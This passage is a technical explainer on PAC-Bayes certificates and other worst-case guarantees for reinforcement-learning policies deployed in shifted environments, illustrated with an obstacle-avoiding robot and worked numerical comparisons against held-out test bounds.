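# PAC-Bayes and worst-case guarantees for reinforcement-learning policies in changed environments

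## Policies, environments and what a guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The resulting decision rule is called a policy. Engineers usually train a policy in one set of environments, often simulated, and then use it in others. For example, a drone trained in simulated rooms has to fly through real ones. Policies often do worse in the new environments. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, calls the mismatch between training environments and the real world inevitable, because simulators learned from data are only approximately right.

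Several families of theorems bound how badly a policy can perform outside its training environments. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") use a sample of training environments to bound performance in new ones from the same distribution, and later extensions allow the distribution to change. Work on robust Markov decision processes finds the worst result over a set of possible dynamics, and related work covers policies whose sensor readings are wrong by a limited amount. All of these guarantees require an assumption, made before testing, about how far the test environments can differ from the training ones. The simplest PAC-Bayes bounds assume that the distribution does not change at all.

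### The robot and its cost

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, often with later rewards discounted. In many problems the policy receives only a partial observation of the state, such as a camera image.

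The running example comes from *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020), which simulates a small wheeled robot crossing a room ten metres square with 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The state is the robot's position and heading. The robot moves at a fixed 2.5 metres per second, so the policy controls only how sharply it turns. The observation is a set of 20 distances from a depth sensor, and the policy weights their inverses so that the robot turns away from nearby objects. Each run lasts 100 steps, or five seconds, and has a cost of 1 if the robot hits something and 0 otherwise.

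In general, cost is a number from 0 to 1 that scores one run. It can be a fraction, for example when it measures how near a drone came to an obstacle. Some papers minimise cost and others maximise return. For the robot, these are equivalent because with a reward of 1 for a clean run and 0 otherwise, expected return is 1 minus expected cost.

A policy also includes the rule for picking actions. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports an example from ProcGen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels. One agent scored 5.1 times chance on unseen levels when it sampled its actions, but below chance when it always took its most probable action. A guarantee for the sampled version would therefore not apply to the other.

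### Where environments come from

In these theorems, an environment is everything outside the policy that affects a run: the dynamics, the obstacles or objects, disturbances such as gusts of wind, and the starting state. The training environments come from a probability distribution D over all possible environments. Majumdar and colleagues assume only that D exists and that the N training rooms are independent draws from it, so nobody has to write D down. Independence means that, once D is fixed, the layout of one room gives no information about the layout of another. This condition is stronger than it looks, since a thousand recordings from one office building, for example, are not independent draws from the world's buildings.

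Test environments come from a distribution D′, which may or may not equal D. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) set up the problem this way in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* and assume no explicit knowledge of either distribution. The policy is used zero-shot, without further training on environments from D′. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define the problem in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* so that a policy with memory may still adapt within a run, for instance by detecting that the floor is slippery, but cannot carry that information over to the next run.

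The survey also gives the usual taxonomy, which it formalizes with contextual MDPs. A contextual MDP is a collection of MDPs indexed by a "context", such as a random seed or a list of physical parameters, that stays fixed during a run and determines the policy's environment. Classical reinforcement learning uses the same single environment for training and testing. In the IID (independent and identically distributed) setting, training and test contexts differ but come from one distribution. In the out-of-distribution setting, they come from different distributions.

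Some out-of-distribution shifts are much harder than others, as Kirk and colleagues illustrate in their survey with friction and gravity. Suppose that in training either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity varies over the same range with friction fixed at 1. Testing at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation. Testing with both at 0.5 is combinatorial interpolation, because the policy was trained on each value but never on the two together. Testing at friction 0.2 is extrapolation, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard method to cope with values entirely outside those used in training.

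They also sort environments by whether the starting states, dynamics, observations or rewards vary. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, add to this list the mechanism that turns the learned policy into executed actions. In the benchmarks and small gridworld experiments they examined, the ranking of methods depended on which component shifted, and no method was best under every shift. A claim that a method is "robust to distribution shift" is therefore nearly meaningless unless it specifies the shift.

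### Three parts of the test cost

Write Ĉ for the policy's average cost on its N training environments, C(D) for its expected cost on fresh environments from D, and C(D′) for its expected cost on test environments. Then, trivially,

C(D′) = Ĉ + [C(D) − Ĉ] + [C(D′) − C(D)].

The training cost Ĉ is measured. The first bracket is the sampling gap, which exists because N is finite. The second is the shift gap, which exists because the test environments are not drawn from D. If the robot crashes in 5% of its training rooms, 9% of all rooms from D and 20% of test rooms, the sampling gap is 4 percentage points and the shift gap is 11.

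Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, made essentially this split, under the names "intrinsic" and "external" error, and complained that research tended to mix the two. More data shrinks the sampling gap. For a policy fixed in advance, the gap is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) with probability at least 1 − δ, when costs lie between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.16 for 100 rooms and 0.051 for 1,000. But a trained policy is selected because it did well on these particular rooms, so its training cost is likely to be too low. If training chooses among 50 candidates, a correction that covers all of them at once raises the bound for 1,000 rooms to 0.068. Neural networks offer infinitely many candidates, so a correction based on their number no longer works. PAC-Bayes theory corrects for the selection in a different way.

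Adding training rooms does not shrink the shift gap. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) proves a version of the split for a slightly different quantity, the value a policy loses by not taking the best action at each step. The upper bound on the intrinsic part depends on the number of training episodes. The upper bound on the extrinsic part depends on two distances that the user has to supply: the distance between training and deployment dynamics, which is multiplied by the square of the run's length, and the distance between starting states.

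The families of theorems divide the work accordingly:

- PAC-Bayes bounds for new environments limit the sampling gap, and so give a ceiling on C(D).
- PAC-Bayes bounds for new runs in one environment also limit a sampling gap, but the sample consists of experience in that environment.
- Extensions to shifted distributions limit the shift gap as well, given a maximum distance between D and D′.
- Robust MDPs limit the damage from altered dynamics, over an explicit set of alternatives to the dynamics assumed in training.
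- Certificates against perturbed observations do the same for altered sensor readings.

Whether a difference between training and test levels counts as sampling or as distribution shift depends on how D is defined. The standard ProcGen protocol trains on 200 levels and tests on the full range, and Kirk and colleagues treat the 200 levels as a sample from one distribution. The number of levels also differed between training and testing in an earlier experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues classed as mostly external error. Both readings are coherent, but a PAC-Bayes bound on new environments requires D to be the generator that produced the training levels.

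A small gap does not show that a policy is good. A robot that crashes in every room has a sampling gap and a shift gap of exactly zero, and Kirk and colleagues make the same point about random policies. A user therefore needs a ceiling on the total loss, not just on the gaps.

### Certificates

A certificate is a computed upper bound on expected cost (or lower bound on expected return) that holds with a stated probability if its assumptions are true. Majumdar and colleagues used 100 training rooms to obtain a certificate of 0.178 for the obstacle-avoiding robot at 99% confidence. They then simulated 100,000 further rooms and estimated the true expected cost at 0.087, so the certificate was valid and about twice the estimated cost.

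The 0.178 means that, on average, the robot will crash in at most 17.8% of rooms. The 99% is the confidence level for that bound, and it refers to the random draw of the training set. If one repeated the procedure many times, drawing 100 new rooms each time, at most one certificate in a hundred would be false on average. The confidence level is 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate the user accepts. The user can't tell from a certificate whether it came from one of the unlucky training sets.

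A certificate is vacuous if it is true but useless because it is no better than what holds by definition, such as "cost is at most 1". With two training rooms, the formula for a fixed policy gives a margin of 1.15 at 99% confidence, so the result is vacuous even if both runs were perfect. Bounds for large models can also be vacuous, even with plenty of data. Farid and colleagues note that the older theories of generalisation often give vacuous bounds for neural networks.

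Even a tight certificate on average cost does not guarantee performance in any single environment. In the simulated rooms, the layout and starting position determine the outcome, so a given steering rule either always gets through a particular room or always crashes there. A robot with a certificate of 0.178 could still fail every time in one recognisable kind of room, such as rooms with a narrow diagonal passage, provided that such rooms make up no more than 17.8% of D. The certificate from Majumdar and colleagues also averages over policies, because their method outputs a distribution over steering rules, from which the robot draws one. Farid and colleagues used a different form of the theorem to certify the single policy they deployed.

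### Distances between D and D′

Any guarantee that allows for a shift has to measure it. Three measures recur.

The KL divergence of D′ from D is the sum, over environments E, of D′(E) × ln[D′(E)/D(E)], which is the average log-ratio when the test environment E is drawn from D′. Total variation is half the sum of |D′(E) − D(E)| over environments. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn D into D′, so it requires a distance between environments.

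In this example, all the obstacles in a room have the same radius. In training, that radius is 10 cm in half the rooms and 20 cm in the other half. Here are three possible test distributions.

| Test distribution D′ | KL divergence of D′ from D | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% at 10 cm, 75% at 20 cm | 0.131 | 0.25 | 2.5 cm |
| 50% at 10 cm, 40% at 20 cm, 10% at 30 cm | infinite | 0.10 | 1 cm |
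| 50% at 10 cm, 40% at 20 cm, 10% at 100 cm | infinite | 0.10 | 8 cm |

In the top row, the KL divergence is 0.25 ln(0.25/0.5) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.5), the total variation is half of 0.25 + 0.25, and a quarter of the probability moves 10 cm. In the middle row, D gives 30 cm obstacles zero probability, so the KL formula divides by zero, although this shift is smaller than the top row's by the other two measures. KL divergence also depends on direction, and in the middle row the KL divergence of D from D′ is only 0.11.

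Total variation has the most direct link to cost. Since costs lie between 0 and 1, expected cost can rise by at most the total variation, which is 0.25 in the top row and 0.10 in the others. KL divergence limits total variation, which is at most the square root of half the KL (0.256 in the top row, against an actual 0.25). But neither measure accounts for the difference in size between a 30 cm obstacle and a one-metre pillar. The Wasserstein distance does, but it limits the rise in expected cost only if cost changes gradually as the environment changes. Qian and colleagues assume this kind of smoothness. A collision cost doesn't have it, because the cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a gap becomes slightly too narrow.

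Kirk and colleagues' friction example shows how much a guarantee depends on the way the change in environment is measured. If every test uses friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5, a pair that never occurred in training, the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation is 1, so bounds based on them allow any cost. The Wasserstein distance, using Euclidean distance in the friction–gravity plane, is between 0.5 and 0.71.

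### Two meanings of "prior"

PAC-Bayes theory uses a prior distribution over policies, which the user fixes before looking at the training environments. This prior does not describe a belief about which rooms the robot will meet. For one version of the robot, Majumdar and colleagues spread it evenly over 50 steering rules; for a robot arm, they centred it near policies that grasp an object at its centre of mass. The prior need not be true, because the bound holds whichever prior the user picks, but a poor choice makes the bound higher.

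The assumption about environment shift is also prior, in the ordinary sense that someone makes it before testing, but it works differently. It requires D′ to lie within some distance B of D, where B is the shift limit. In one experiment, Majumdar and colleagues changed how often obstacles of each size appeared and set B at a KL divergence of 0.0819. They could calculate this figure because they had written both distributions themselves, and it was finite because both covered the same range of radii, from 0.1 to 1.1 metres. If the true D′ is farther than B from D, the certificate may be false, and the training rooms cannot reveal the error because they all came from D.

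## PAC-Bayes bounds for new environments from the same source

PAC-Bayes bounds add a penalty to correct for choosing a policy based on its performance in the training environments. The penalty grows as training moves away from the policy prior. David McAllester published the original bounds in 1999 for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to label new ones. Majumdar and colleagues showed that the same bounds apply to robots with almost no change to the mathematics.

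### From labelled examples to rooms

Their argument is a reduction, meaning that it rewrites one problem as another that already has a solution. Each part of supervised learning has a counterpart in policy learning:

| Supervised learning | Policy learning |
|---|---|
| Input, such as a photograph | Environment, such as a room with obstacles |
| Hypothesis, which maps an input to a label | Rollout function, which maps an environment to a run |
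| Loss, which scores the label | Cost, which scores the run |

The rollout function takes an environment, runs the policy in it from start to finish, and outputs the resulting sequence of states and actions. This sequence serves as the label does in supervised learning. The rollout function contains everything that makes control hard, including how an early turn changes what the robot sees later. The theorem treats the function as a black box, so it applies equally whether the physics is simple or complicated.

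A whole run therefore counts as one data point. A robot that takes 100 steps in each of 100 rooms makes 10,000 decisions, but N in the theorem is 100.

The reduction requires that the environment and the policy together determine the run. They do, because the environment is defined to include every random influence on the run. Majumdar and colleagues also describe a way to keep some randomness, such as sensor noise, separate from the environment. They treat the noise as extra parameters drawn at random alongside the policy's own. Training can't change the distribution of the noise, so the noise adds nothing to the penalty. This method requires that the user can sample the noise and that the noise is independent of the policy's parameters.

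Other bounds from supervised learning carry over by the same reduction. Majumdar and colleagues mention bounds based on algorithmic stability (how little the learned rule changes when one training example changes) and on sample compression (whether a small part of the training set would have produced the same rule). They suggest that both suit a single fixed policy better than PAC-Bayes, which certifies a distribution over policies.

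### The theorem

The user fixes a policy prior P₀, draws N training environments from D, and then chooses a policy posterior P by any method, not necessarily Bayes' rule. The robot draws its policy from P, so in this section Ĉ and C(D) are averages over both policies and environments.

The theorem measures the gap between Ĉ and C(D) with the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability p and the other with probability q:

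kl(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 and N is at least 8. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments, every posterior P satisfies

kl(Ĉ ‖ C(D)) ≤ R, where R = [KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / N.

This version, due to Andreas Maurer, slightly improves on McAllester's. The left side is zero when the expected cost equals the training cost and grows as they move apart, so a small R keeps them close. The certificate is the largest q for which kl(Ĉ ‖ q) is at most R. This is the KL-inverse form of the bound, and a computer can solve for q quickly.

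There is also a simpler form. Pinsker's inequality states that kl(p ‖ q) is at least 2(p − q)², which gives

C(D) ≤ Ĉ + √(R/2).

The numerator of R has two terms, and both are divided by the number of environments. The first, KL(P ‖ P₀), is a penalty for moving the posterior away from the prior during training. It is zero if the two are equal, and infinite if the posterior gives positive probability to policies that have zero probability under the prior. The second, ln(2√N/δ), depends on the confidence level, and going from 99% to 99.9% confidence adds only 2.3 to the numerator.

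The square-root form is easier to read, but it can be much looser when the training cost is low. If R is 0.0127 and the robot never crashed in training, the square-root form gives a certificate of 0.080 and the KL inverse gives 0.013. The square-root form is looser because it doesn't account for costs varying less by chance when their average is near zero. For example, a fixed policy with a true crash rate of 8% would almost never get through 1,000 rooms without a crash.

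Most reinforcement learning theory uses "PAC" for a different kind of guarantee, which applies to learning in a given MDP. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, defines an algorithm as PAC if, with a stated probability, it finds a policy within a small distance ε of the best possible one after a specified number of episodes. A PAC-Bayes certificate for new environments doesn't measure how close a policy is to the best one, so a robot could have an excellent certificate even if a much better steering rule existed.

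### Why the theorem holds

Majumdar and colleagues take the theorem from Maurer without proving it, but the proof is short. For a policy π, let Δ(π) be N times kl(training cost of π ‖ expected cost of π). Δ(π) is large when the cost of π on the training environments is a poor estimate of its expected cost.

The first half of the proof is a change of measure, which relates averages over the posterior to averages over the prior. For any posterior P,

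average of Δ under P ≤ KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(average of e^Δ under P₀).

To prove the inequality, we can write the average of e^Δ under P₀ as an average under P by weighting each policy π by P₀(π)/P(π). The logarithm of this weighted average is at least the average under P of the logarithm of e^Δ × P₀/P, which equals the average of Δ under P minus KL(P ‖ P₀). Rearranging gives the inequality.

This step removes P from the last term, which is the hard part of the problem. That term depends only on the prior, which the user chose before seeing the training environments.

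The second half uses concentration, the tendency of averages over many independent draws to be close to their expected values. Maurer showed that, for a fixed policy, the average of e^Δ over all possible training sets is at most 2√N. The same bound holds after averaging over policies drawn from P₀, because P₀ does not depend on the training set. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 2√N exceeds 2√N/δ with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the last term in the inequality is at most ln(2√N/δ).

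The last step goes from the average of Δ to the average costs. Because kl is convex, kl of the averages is at most the average of kl. Dividing by N gives the theorem.

The proof requires the user to choose P₀ before seeing the training environments. Otherwise, the average over policies would no longer be an average over *fixed* policies, and Maurer's limit of 2√N would not apply. The unlucky event does not depend on the posterior P, so a training set is either lucky or unlucky for all posteriors at once, and the user can try thousands of them without weakening the guarantee.

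### Training by minimising the bound

The bound holds for every posterior at once, so a user can search for the posterior with the lowest bound. Majumdar and colleagues train policies this way. They minimise the square-root form of the bound, which is easier to optimise, and then report the KL-inverse form for the resulting posterior, which is lower and equally valid. During training, the square-root term acts as a regulariser, a penalty that discourages the policy from fitting chance features of the training set.

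If the set of policies is finite, the user first runs each policy in every training environment. For 50 steering rules and 1,000 rooms, this takes 50,000 simulations of about a hundredth of a second each, or about eight minutes on one processor. The results give each rule's training cost. Minimising the average training cost alone would put all the probability on the rule with the lowest cost, but the penalty keeps the distribution closer to the prior.

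The bound is smallest when each rule's probability is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−4Nmc), where c is the rule's training cost and m is the size of the square-root term. Under a uniform prior, rules with nearly equal training costs get similar probabilities, and clearly worse rules get almost none. For 50 rules with this prior and 1,000 rooms at 99% confidence, m lies between 0.066 and 0.080, so a rule that crashes in one more room per hundred than the best rule gets between 4% and 7% of the best rule's probability.

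Majumdar and colleagues find this minimum by fixing the margin and solving the remaining problem, which is convex, so any local minimum is also the global one. They repeat this for 100 values of the margin and keep the best answer. With 100 training rooms, each solution took about 0.05 seconds.

This enumeration is impossible for a neural network. Majumdar and colleagues instead give each weight its own Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a variance s that training adjusts. If the prior for that weight has mean μ₀ and variance s₀, the weight adds

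½ [s/s₀ + (μ − μ₀)²/s₀ − 1 + ln(s₀/s)]

to the penalty. Moving the mean by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5, and halving the standard deviation adds 0.32. These are small amounts for a steering rule with ten free weights. But halving the standard deviation of 10,000 weights adds about 3,200, and with 1,000 training environments the certificate is then vacuous. A large network gets a useful certificate only if most of its weights can stay close to their prior distributions, random noise included, without spoiling its behaviour.

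Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to lower the objective. At each step, the computer draws one network from the current posterior, runs it in the training environments and adjusts the posterior's means and variances. A collision cost gives no direction for these adjustments, because a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change whether the robot crashes. Majumdar and colleagues therefore train on a smooth substitute. For the wheeled robot, the substitute depends on how close the robot came to an obstacle. For the robot arm, they tried 750 grasps on each training object, picked the successful one that tolerated the largest error in wrist angle, and penalised the network according to how far its grasp was from that one. They still compute the certificate from the original cost of 0 or 1, so it remains valid even if a bad substitute makes the guarantee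 weaker.

Gaussian posteriors need a further correction because the training cost cannot be averaged exactly over infinitely many networks. Majumdar and colleagues draw L networks from the finished posterior and use them to compute an upper bound on the average. This bound fails with probability at most δ′, so the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. They set δ to 0.009 and δ′ to 0.001, for 99% confidence.

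Sampling more networks can tighten the bound considerably. If the sampled networks have an average training cost of 0.08, then 1,000 of them give an upper bound of 0.118, and 30,000 give 0.086, before the PAC-Bayes theorem adds its own margin. Majumdar and colleagues used only 1,000 samples for the robot arm and suspected that more would have improved its certificate. Drawing more samples takes computing time but requires no new environments.

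### An example with 50 policies

Suppose a user has 50 steering rules, a uniform policy prior, 1,000 training rooms and a training cost of 0.08, and wants 99% confidence. The penalty is largest when the posterior puts all its probability on one rule, which makes it ln 50, or 3.91. The confidence term is ln(2√1000/0.01), or 8.75. So R is at most (3.91 + 8.75)/1,000, or 0.0127.

The square-root form adds √(0.0127/2), or 0.080, and gives a certificate of 0.16. The KL inverse gives 0.13.

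More than two thirds of R comes from the confidence term. If the posterior had equaled the prior, with the same training cost of 0.08, the certificate would have been 0.121. Picking one rule out of 50 raises the certificate by less than a percentage point.

With so few policies, correcting for selection by counting works better than PAC-Bayes. A user divides δ among the 50 rules and applies a formula for fixed policies to each. With the same kl function, this gives 0.120, slightly lower than what PAC-Bayes gives even when its penalty is zero. The PAC-Bayes bound is higher because it includes the factor 2√N, which is about 63 here, while counting adds a factor of only 50.

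The comparison reverses for large sets of rules, where PAC-Bayes gives the tighter bound. Suppose there are a million rules and a tenth of them have a training cost of 0.08. Counting requires a correction for all million rules and gives a bound of 0.142. A PAC-Bayes posterior spread evenly over the good tenth has a penalty of only ln 10 and gives a bound of about 0.126. The PAC-Bayes penalty depends on the share of good policies in the prior, so the number of policies can be infinite, which makes the method attractive for neural networks.

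### The assumptions

The theorem places no restriction on the robot's dynamics, its sensors or the size of its network. But several conditions are essential:

- The training environments must be independent draws from D. Suppose 1,000 rooms come from 50 buildings, with 20 rooms from each. A user could repair the argument by treating each building as one environment and averaging the cost over its rooms, but N would then be 50, and the certificate in the example would rise from 0.13 to 0.37.
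- The user must fix the policy prior without looking at the environments that go into the bound.
- The cost must have known limits. A user can rescale any such cost to run from 0 to 1, but this also rescales the margin. If the worst possible damage is $1 million, a margin of 0.05 means $50,000.
- The user must be able to find the cost of any candidate policy in each training environment. A simulator is the usual way. Majumdar and colleagues note that running the real robot would also do, at least for tasks such as grasping where failure is harmless, and no model of the robot is then necessary.
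- Test environments must come from D as well. The shift limit B is zero.

The last condition is the most demanding, and it applies to the simulator too. If the training costs come from simulated runs, the theorem's guarantee covers only simulated runs, not the shift caused by any mismatch between simulated and real physics. Majumdar and colleagues also derived a version that allows shifts up to a set limit, which belongs with the bounds for changed distributions.

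The guarantee is of some use even when B is zero. A warehouse that buys objects from one unchanging catalogue, or a game with a fixed level generator, may satisfy the condition fairly well, and the theorem then applies to new objects or levels.

### How much depends on the policy prior

The certificate is valid for any policy prior, but a poor prior can easily make it useless. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, worked out how good the prior has to be. Their results are for supervised learning, but the reduction extends them to policies.

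Picard-Weibel and colleagues proved that the distribution of training costs among policies drawn at random from the prior completely determines the lowest certificate that any posterior can achieve. Two tasks with the same distribution of costs have the same best certificate, even if one uses ten weights and the other ten million. The theorem holds for a wide class of PAC-Bayes bounds that includes Maurer's. They also proved that moving the prior's probability towards lower training costs never worsens the best certificate.

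A prior's average error is a poor guide to how good a guarantee it will lead to. In one example with 500 data points and 95% confidence, the first prior gives equal probability to a perfect predictor and one that is wrong half the time, so its average error is 25%. The second puts all its probability on a single predictor with an error of 10%. The first prior leads to the better guarantee, an error of at most 6.2% compared with 15.5%, because training can shift the probability to the perfect predictor at a penalty of only about ln 2.

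Because the penalty is logarithmic, the bound can be useful even when most draws from the prior are poor policies. Suppose the user of the robot with 1,000 rooms would accept a certificate of 0.20. The prior is then good enough if about one draw in 10²⁰ produces a steering rule with a training cost of 0.08 or less.

This is a serious requirement for neural networks, although it sounds minor. Picard-Weibel and colleagues studied MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, using a bound by Olivier Catoni that is simpler than Maurer's and somewhat looser. To certify an error of 1.5% at 96.5% confidence, the prior must give a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to predictors with a training error below 1.65%. They compared this with a hypothetical prior that already sorts the images perfectly into 20 groups, two per digit, and only guesses which digit goes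 with each group. Even this prior reaches the required accuracy with a probability of only 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰. Tighter bounds would require a smaller probability, but how much smaller is still unknown.

For robots, engineering knowledge can often help in choosing a good prior. Majumdar and colleagues used very simple priors, but they suggest building in a physics model, an existing controller or demonstrations by a human expert. Picard-Weibel and colleagues report one success of this kind in image recognition, where another team's prior favoured networks that can be compressed into a short description. They credit the result more to the idea of compression than to PAC-Bayes.

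The more common solution in deep learning is to train the prior. The user splits the data in two, trains a network on the first part, centres the prior on that network and computes the bound from the second part. The bound is valid because the prior does not depend on the second part. But this raises the question of whether a PAC-Bayes bound is needed, since a trained network and held-out data are enough for an ordinary test.

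### Certificates from held-out environments

An ordinary held-out test needs much less theory. The user trains a policy on some environments by any method, runs it on n others, and computes a bound from its average cost there. Because the policy is fixed before it runs on the second set, the bound needs no correction for selection. The bound is the largest q for which kl(held-out cost ‖ q) is at most ln(1/δ)/n. Unlike the PAC-Bayes bound, it has no policy prior, penalty or factor of 2√N, and it applies to the single policy that the robot will use.

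*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to new environments. Given a set of MDPs, its algorithms search for a policy that is safe on others from the same distribution, with probabilistic guarantees under several definitions of safety. The underlying logic is that of a pass-fail test. Suppose a robot may be deployed only if its crash rate is certified with 99% confidence to be at most 10%. If it is tested in 500 held-out rooms, it passes if it crashes in 30 or fewer.

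The next table compares the methods on the earlier example, with 50 steering rules, 99% confidence and an average cost of 0.08 on the environments each method uses to compute its bound.

| Method | Environments for training | Environments for the bound | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, square-root form | 1,000 | the same 1,000 | 0.160 |
| PAC-Bayes, KL inverse | 1,000 | the same 1,000 | 0.130 |
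| Counting the 50 rules | 1,000 | the same 1,000 | 0.120 |
| Held-out bound | 800 | 200 others | 0.151 |
| Held-out bound | 500 | 500 others | 0.122 |
| Held-out bound | 1,000 | 1,000 others | 0.109 |

An even split gives a better guarantee than PAC-Bayes, and a second set of 1,000 rooms gives a clearly better one. Picard-Weibel and colleagues found the same pattern in published results for 14 image and tabular classification tasks. Each result used a prior trained on part of the data, so they could test the network at the centre of the prior on the rest. The error bound from this held-out test was lower than the PAC-Bayes bound in 13 of the 14 cases. For one network on MNIST, the held-out bound was 1.20%, compared with 1.55% for PAC-Bayes. For a nine-layer network on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, the bounds were 25.8% and 29.0%. The exception was a data set on electricity, where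 the held-out bound was 22.9% and the PAC-Bayes bound was 22.3%.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayes with a trained prior is mostly a complicated way to get a slightly worse test bound. In these experiments the prior usually has a small variance, so the posterior stays almost identical to it and nearly all the learning happens before the PAC-Bayes step. This criticism seems right for trained priors, but it applies less to the work of Majumdar and colleagues, who fixed their priors by hand and used every environment for training.

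That is also the main defense of PAC-Bayes, which uses all the data both to train the policy and to certify it, whereas a held-out test has to withhold some from training. The table shows the size of this advantage. Picard-Weibel and colleagues report that test sets usually take 10% to 35% of the data. Holding out 20% of the rooms gives a bound of 0.151, which is worse than the PAC-Bayes bound of 0.130. At the same average cost, a held-out bound needs about 364 of the 1,000 rooms to match PAC-Bayes.

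The table also makes the held-out method look better than it should, because it assumes that a policy trained on 500 rooms does as well on new rooms as one trained on 1,000 rooms does on its own training set, when it would usually do somewhat worse. With an even split, the held-out method loses its advantage if the policy crashes in 8.7% of the held-out rooms instead of 8%. A difference this small could easily arise for a neural network that is still improving with more data, but it is less likely for a choice among 50 simple rules.

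If a team tests a policy on held-out rooms, dislikes the result, retrains and tests again on the same rooms, it is using those rooms to select a policy, and the simple formula no longer applies. Correcting for 50 attempts on 500 rooms raises the certificate from 0.122 to about 0.14. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any number of attempts on the same data, as long as the prior stays fixed. A team that tests only once does not need this protection, but repeated testing is hard to avoid in a long engineering project.

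The value of PAC-Bayes therefore depends largely on how hard it is to obtain new environments. When a program generates the rooms, testing a policy on 100,000 new ones at a hundredth of a second per run takes about 17 minutes, and an average cost of 0.08 on them gives a certificate of 0.083. No PAC-Bayes bound computed from 1,000 rooms can match this, so a user who has such a generator is better off running the test. PAC-Bayes is most useful when environments are hard to obtain, as with scanned buildings or physical objects, and the user also has a good idea in advance of what a successful policy looks like.

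The bound can still be useful as a training objective when a held-out test supplies the final certificate. In the grasping experiment by Majumdar and colleagues, a network trained without the PAC-Bayes penalty did slightly worse on new objects than one trained with it. A user can train with the penalty and then test one policy from the posterior on fresh environments, as long as those environments also come from D.

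## PAC-Bayes bounds for new runs in the same environment

Researchers also use "generalisation" for a narrower guarantee, which covers a policy's performance on new runs in the environment that produced its data. The wheeled robot, for example, would always drive in the same room, with the cylinders in the same places. The environment distribution D then contains only one MDP, and runs differ only in their starting state and random noise.

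If the user can restart the robot, whole runs are independent, so the PAC-Bayes theorem for new environments applies unchanged, with each run as one data point. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, each step's reward counts 1% less than the previous step's, and the return is at most 100 times R_max, the largest possible reward for one step. With 1,000 runs, a KL divergence of 10 between policy posterior and policy prior, and 95% confidence, the square-root form of the theorem guarantees that the expected return is at most 9.3 R_max below the average return over those runs.

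This approach reduces each run to one number, although a run of 500 steps contains much more information. It also needs many separate runs. Several papers therefore use individual steps as data, which requires handling the dependence between steps.

### Dependent steps and mixing time

Each state in a run depends on the one before it, so 1,000 consecutive steps contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. Suppose a robot patrols two rooms and at each step has a 1% chance of crossing to the other room. Its current room almost determines its room at the next step, but is of very little use for predicting its room 500 steps later.

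The mixing time measures how long this dependence lasts. Each state the robot could start in gives a probability distribution over its state t steps later. The mixing time τ(ε) is the smallest t for which the total variation distance between these distributions is at most ε for every pair of starting states. For the two rooms, this distance is 0.98ᵗ, which first falls below 1/4 at t = 69.

A system may also never mix. If the policy and the dynamics are both deterministic, trajectories from two different starting states can stay different forever, and only restarting the robot breaks the dependence.

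### Early bounds on value functions

*PAC-Bayesian Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning* (Fard and Pineau, 2010) introduced the first PAC-Bayes bounds for learning from a fixed batch of experience, and these applied to problems with a finite number of states. The prior was a distribution over models of the dynamics or over value functions, rather than over policies. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy.

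Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári (2012), in *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to continuous states. They used the Bellman equation, which states that the value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected value of the next state. A wrong value function usually violates this equation, and the size of the violation is its Bellman error. Their theorem has the form

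average squared value error ≤ [observed squared Bellman error + margin − noise] / (1 − γ)².

The margin depends on the KL divergence, the number of steps in the data and constants that reflect how fast the system mixes. The noise term corrects for randomness in rewards and transitions, which produces an observed error even for the true value function.

Dividing by (1 − γ)² makes the bound much looser as the horizon grows. A small Bellman error at every step can add up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and squaring the total gives a factor of 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The margin grows too, because the largest possible value is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). Overall, the data needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000.

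### A bound on the return itself

Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, avoid the Bellman error and bound the expected return directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy posterior P satisfies

expected return ≥ average weighted return − R_max √[S × τ_min × (KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(√2/δ)) / T].

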